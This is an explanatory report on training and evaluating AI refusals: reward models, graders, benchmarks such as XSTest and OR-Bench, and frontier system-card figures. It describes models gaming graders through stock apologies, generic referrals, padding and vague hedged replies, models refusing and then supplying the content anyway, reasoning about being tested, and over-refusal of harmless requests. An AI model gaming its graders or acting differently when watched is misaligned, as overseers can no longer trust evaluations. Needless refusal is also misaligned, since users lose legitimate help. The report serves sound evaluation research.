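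Training favours whatever scores highest, which may be a kind of reply that nobody thought to test. Before training, the developer can have the starting model write 64 replies to each of 50 prompts, then read only the highest-scoring reply to each. If those replies are long, vague or full of reassurance, training will probably make the model write more replies like them.

### What existing reward models prefer

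Many developers start from a public reward model, which scores refusals by preferences the developer did not choose. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models that ranked well on the RewardBench leaderboard, along with GPT-4o as a judge. They had each model score the five kinds of reply from their user study, which ranged from hard refusal to full compliance.

The replies were to 485 requests, of which 45 sounded harmless and 440 came from CASE-Bench, a set of requests that sound harmful but are harmless in the right context. The researchers presented each request three times, once alone, once with a harmless motive and once with a malicious one.

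The motive strongly affected how most of the reward models ranked responses. For the harmless-sounding requests, they favored full or partial compliance when the motive was harmless, and hard or explained refusals when it was malicious. On CASE-Bench, two ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower. Partial compliance often came last among the four kinds of refusal, although users had liked it best. Several reward models ranked a hard refusal first when the motive was malicious.

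A reward model's existing preferences matter when a developer adds safety rules to it or multiplies its score by a safety score. If the reward model always favours full compliance, only the safety grader discourages harmful responses. A reward model that favours hard refusals on suspicious requests will counteract any reward for explanations and alternatives.

The low scores for partial compliance are harder to interpret. The partially compliant replies hid what they left out, so a reward model could reasonably mark them down for that, and a developer who wants openness should want it to. Zheng and colleagues instead treat the low scores as a fault in the reward models, and suggest that the scores partly explain why the nine chatbots they tested rarely complied partially.

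The researchers also rescaled each reward model's scores to a common average and spread. This makes the models easier to compare, but it removes how many points separate a good refusal from a bad one, which a developer needs to know to set weights.

### Ways to score well with a poor reply

If a grader gives credit for something that is easy to write, the model will learn to write it whether or not it helps the user.

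Apologies are the simplest case. OpenAI's rule-based rewards gave credit for a brief apology in a hard refusal, and a model can earn that credit with the same two words every time. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026 the rate was between 0% and 4%. The study doesn't show what caused either figure, but such a large change suggests that the apologies came from training choices and had little to do with the requests.

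Graders also tend to judge the least important features most reliably. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label refusals and compared its labels with those of two people. GPT-5.5 agreed with them on whether the reply apologised in 97% of refusals, but on whether it supplied a real alternative in only 83%, and on whether it recommended a different course of action as morally better in 81%. If a reward gives equal weight to an apology and an alternative, the apology will provide the cleaner training signal.

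Generic referrals are another easy way for a model to appear helpful. When a user asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and recommended a mental health professional to anyone having thoughts of harming others. That may be good advice in some cases, but a model can attach it to almost any violent request. Anthropic's 2022 chatbot also gave generic referrals. Li and colleagues add that such advice can insult users by implying that they are mentally ill.

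To test whether a grader checks that suggested alternatives fit the request, a developer can take the alternative from one refusal and paste it into a refusal of a different request. For example, a suggestion to try a free image editor should lose most of its credit when the user has asked for help with a tax return. If the score hardly changes, the grader is rewarding the presence of a suggestion regardless of its relevance.

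A model can raise its score by padding its replies if the grader adds up points, as the model trained on weighted medical criteria did with very long replies. A refusal grader that gives credit for each alternative would also encourage padding. The developer can instead have the grader score only the best alternative, or only the first, so that listing five more adds no points.

A model can avoid a penalty for refusing by giving a vague, hedged reply that the refusal grader doesn't count as a refusal and the safety grader doesn't mark as unsafe. The Qwen team's hybrid reward, which penalised every refusal, probably encouraged such replies. A yes-or-no refusal grader can't detect them on harmless requests either. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* averages the scores from its refusal grader and a general reward model, which can lower the score of a reply that technically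 answers but says little.

The reverse also happens, when a reply states a refusal and then supplies what it refused. Li and colleagues saw enough mismatches in both directions that they told their judge to ignore the reply's stated intent and check whether it carried out the request. Anthropic reports a similar problem in its 2026 system card (a document describing a model's tests and risks) for Claude Fable 5.1. In one test, the model declined to name the injection dose a user had asked for but then gave specific details about how to make an injection safer, so a grader that read only the first sentence would have passed the reply.

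A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for "metagaming", the model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI can measure this only when the model writes it down, and found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A low rate of written metagaming is therefore weak evidence that the model would refuse in the same way outside a test.

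### Defences

The most direct defence is a strict verifier, which gives credit only if the reply contains something specific, such as the rule that the request breaks or a named tool and a first step for using it. A strict verifier will also reject some good replies that its criteria don't cover. For a bonus, this is usually the safer error, because a good refusal that misses the bonus still earns the basic reward for refusing correctly.

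Developers should also use different graders for training and testing. If the training grader misses vague replies, it will miss them in the test too, and the model will look better than it is. The Qwen team avoided this by testing with two other judges, although they disagreed considerably about how safe the hybrid model was. OpenAI applies the same principle to test prompts. In its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, half the prompts came from an attacking model that had produced none of the training data.

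Even independent judges can share blind spots, so people have to read some of the replies. Li and colleagues had two people label 100 replies before they relied on a judge for 3,200. The two people agreed perfectly on whether each reply complied and on what reason it gave. Reading random replies is enough to estimate a grader's error rate, but it is an inefficient way to find replies that exploit the grader. It is better to also read the highest-scoring replies, those on which two graders disagree, and any group of replies that has become much more common during training.

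Human checks need care too. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports that one researcher inspected 50 replies on which the two judges had disagreed, and agreed with one judge on 47 and the other on 41. Two judges who label a reply differently can't both match the researcher's label, so either the sample included replies on which the judges agreed or the count used broader labels.

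### What the main benchmarks count as failure

After training, developers usually turn to public test sets. Four of them cover most of the behaviour a good refusal policy needs:

| Test | What it contains | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts | Refusing a harmless prompt, or answering an unsafe one |
| OR-Bench | Harmless prompts that look like harmful requests, and a smaller set of harmful ones | Refusing a harmless prompt, or answering a harmful one |
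| CoCoNot | Requests that a model should not simply carry out because they are unsafe, incomplete, beyond its abilities, impossible to settle or based on treating it as human, along with similar requests that it should answer | Complying with the first kind, or declining the second |
| AbstentionBench | Questions with no reliable answer, for instance because they leave out information or assume something false | Answering anyway |

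When given a classic XSTest prompt about how to kill a Python process, Llama 2 refused to give advice on harming "any living being, including a Python process". Errors like this come from the prompt's wording. OR-Bench relies more on borderline topics. For example, Llama 3 8B refused to help with a website for debatable content and free speech.

The tests can score the same reply differently. When a question leaves out a necessary detail, AbstentionBench counts a request for that detail as a success, but a judge on XSTest might count a similar reply as a failure to answer.

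One model can have three different over-refusal rates on the same prompts, depending on how the judge treats vague replies. A search for stock refusal phrases counts a vague reply as an answer. The human evaluators for *Refuse without Refusal* had only two labels and had to call a reply a refusal if it did not provide the requested information. Al Hasan and Biswas told their judges to label evasive replies as refusals.

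Unsafe compliance is similarly hard to measure, because a reply that isn't a refusal isn't necessarily harmful. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used XSTest to test an Olmo model that had no chat training. When the model didn't refuse an unsafe prompt, WildGuard labelled 62% of its replies harmful. Counting every non-refusal as unsafe would have overstated the number of harmful replies by about 60%. Even the 62% includes replies that only began to comply or repeated the request.

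### How far the tests agree

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open models on XSTest, OR-Bench and two sets of prompts about social groups. These are some of their results, with a Llama model as the judge:

| Model | Harmless refused (OR-Bench) | Harmful answered unsafely (OR-Bench) | Harmless refused (XSTest) | Harmful answered unsafely (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.4% | 0% | 17.6% | 0% |
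| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% | 7.6% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% | 0% | 28.0% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% | 2.8% | 19.5% |
| Teuken 7B | 4.6% | 9.0% | 20.0% | 3.0% |

The XSTest columns show percentages of the 250 harmless prompts and of the 200 harmful prompts, calculated separately. Al Hasan and Biswas published lower percentages, such as 4.22% instead of 7.6% for Llama 3 8B. Their percentages correspond to whole numbers of prompts only if they are calculated from all 450 prompts.

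Some models over-refuse at very different rates on the two tests. Airavata, an Indian model, refused two-fifths of the harmless prompts on OR-Bench but hardly any on XSTest. Teuken, a European model, over-refused far more on XSTest than on OR-Bench. A developer who trained against one of these sets could easily miss over-refusal that the other reveals.

Across all the models, over-refusal and unsafe compliance had almost no correlation (−0.03). Airavata did badly on both measures and Qwen2.5 did well on both. Models differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and those differences can hide a trade-off within each model. When researchers changed a penalty or a weight in a single model, the two errors usually moved in opposite directions, so a developer who reduces one may increase the other.

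The choice of judge affected measured rates of unsafe compliance much more than over-refusal rates. A second judge, from the Qwen family, gave almost the same over-refusal rates as the first, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation for unsafe compliance was only 0.36. On one set of prompts, Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe compliance rate was 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other.

This kind of disagreement is likely when failures are rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 replies are unsafe, and a judge catches all 5 but also wrongly flags 1% of the safe replies. It flags about 15 replies, three times the true number of unsafe ones. When a model is nearly safe, people need to read every flagged reply, because most of the flags may be mistakes.

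Averages can also hide higher error rates for particular groups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in a test about social groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. The older Llama 3 8B declined to respond when a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Some models also handled harmful prompts about certain groups poorly. Airavata, for example, gave unsafe replies to 9% of those about people with mental disabilities. Developers should therefore report the rates of wrong refusals and unsafe replies for each group as well as overall.

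### Testing the quality of a refusal

None of these benchmarks measures how good a correct refusal is. On every harmful prompt, "I can't help with that" gets the same pass as a refusal that gives a true reason and a useful alternative.

Li and colleagues' labels come closer. The labels for each refusal cover the kind of reason the model gave, whether it criticised the request, and whether it offered or supplied an alternative. These measures are fairly stable. When the researchers collected new replies from 13 of the models with a partly different set of prompts, the rates changed by an average of 3.4 percentage points.

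These results show why tone should be tested separately. The models were more sympathetic when refusing requests about suicide and self-harm than on other topics, yet about 40% of those refusals still presented what the user had asked for as wrong. Clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgemental attitude towards people in that situation. A test that only checked whether the models withheld dangerous information would have passed all of these replies.

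The labels can't show whether an alternative works, and Li and colleagues did not ask users how they felt about the refusals. The Constructive Score and the four-point scale OpenAI used for safe completions rate helpfulness, but a language model assigns both scores.

Developers could run a more demanding test by giving people a legitimate task along with the model's refusal, then checking whether they can finish the task. For the Photoshop request, people would try to prepare a set of images using only the information in the refusal. Developers could do this on a small sample and use the results to check their automatic graders.

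### What combined figures hide

Researchers often combine safety and over-refusal into one number, such as an F1 score. Suppose that two models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies to harmful requests | 2 | 18 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 18 | 2 |
| F1 (harmonic mean of the two success rates) | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Total cost if an unsafe reply is five times as bad | 28 | 92 |

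The F1 scores are identical, but under the developer's own penalties, the total for Model B's errors is more than three times as high. Readers can recalculate the last row with their own penalties if they have both error rates, but not from the F1 score alone.

Under a second definition, F1 depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the test. This version combines recall, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, with precision, the share of its refusals that are correct. For example, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.95 on a test with 200 of each. If the test has 2,000 harmless requests instead, the model's F1 drops to 0.78 even though its behaviour is the same. *Refuse without Refusal* avoids this problem by reporting recall, precision and F1 beside the share of each prompt set that the model answered.

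Reporting only one kind of error can hide over-refusal. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model that reads images so that it would refuse questions outside a permitted subject. With each of two versions of their method, the model refused 95% of the questions outside that subject, but it also refused 97% of the permitted questions with one version and only 0.5% with the other.

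Averages over several benchmarks can also mislead when scores are missing. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) warns that its own script averages whichever scores are present. If a model gives unsafe replies at rates of 2%, 4% and 12% on three tests, the average is 6%. If the third score is missing, the average falls to 3% and the model looks twice as safe.

Evaluators need to calculate helpfulness separately for safe replies. Suppose one model replies safely to all 100 harmful requests and averages 1.9 for helpfulness on OpenAI's scale from 1 to 4. Another gives 80 safe replies that average 1.5 and 20 complete, dangerous answers that score 4. The second model has a higher overall average, 2.0, only because dangerous answers are helpful to the person who asked. When only safe replies are counted, the first model scores higher, 1.9 to 1.5.

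This correction can introduce its own bias. If a model answers the hardest requests unsafely, those requests are left out of its average, leaving those for which a good alternative was easy to find. The developer should therefore report how many replies were safe and compare the two models on the requests that both handled safely.

### Current frontier models

Anthropic's system cards report both errors on matching sets of prompts, which cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The harmless prompts concern sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer. Anthropic tests each model alone and again with the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation) from claude.ai, its consumer service. These results come from the Fable 5.1 card:

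| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests, model alone | Safe replies, with claude.ai prompt | Harmless requests refused, model alone | Harmless requests refused, with claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Over-refusal has almost disappeared on this test. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused no harmless requests, but it gave more unsafe replies than the other three models. Most of the gap in unsafe replies between it and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, including the question about an injection dose. Anthropic grades these replies strictly and says that many of those it marked as failures actively discouraged drug use. Some of the apparent loss in safety may therefore reflect disagreement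 about how much harm-reduction advice a model should give.

The system prompt made every model safer but also more likely to refuse. For Fable 5.1, unsafe replies to harmful requests fell from 5.3% to 0.5%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 0% to 0.34%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. If they made up 1 in 100 sensitive requests, the prompt would cause about seven needless refusals for each unsafe reply it prevented.

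Longer conversations are harder to handle safely than single requests. On child safety, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt replied safely to 99.9% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of conversations in which a simulated user kept pushing. With the claude.ai system prompt, it behaved appropriately throughout all of them.

Results also vary by task. According to Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5, the model refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but it also refused more harmless ones.

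OpenAI also reports both kinds of error for GPT-6 Astra, but the two companies' figures aren't comparable:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests in set policy areas | Difficult conversations, chosen because earlier models handled them badly |
| Safety | Share of replies that did not facilitate the requested harm | Share of replies and actions that its policies allow |
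| Over-refusal | Share of harmless requests that the model declined to engage with | Helpfulness on legitimate requests |

The same model could score 95% on Anthropic's prompts and 80% on OpenAI's. OpenAI warns against comparing scores even between its own system cards, because its policies, graders and prompts change. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gave unjustified refusals as a percentage change from the previous model, which shows the direction of change but not how often the model refuses.

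Anthropic's measure of over-refusal counts only requests that the model declined to engage with, so it doesn't count watered-down answers. OpenAI's measure averages helpfulness, so it could detect those answers, but it doesn't show how many users got no help.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests also measure how well a model resists a persistent attacker. The attacker can adapt over several turns and try repeatedly, and the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help. This is much stricter than averaging over attempts. If a model resists 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, it has a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row.

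Both companies run most of these tests without the classifiers their products use, so the results can differ greatly from what users experience. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests in Anthropic's test. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, outside testers of the public version got refusals on about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

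When the safeguards stopped Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 could take over. Testers then had to decide whether to count a task as a refusal if Opus 4.8 completed it. Vals AI published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure.

A tester needs access to both the model and its safeguards to separate their effects. SecureBio had this access for GPT-6.2 Astra, and also tested a version with no biological safeguards. Most outside testers see only the finished product, which can change while the model stays the same. For example, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked by about 85%, a change that tests of the model alone would not have detected.
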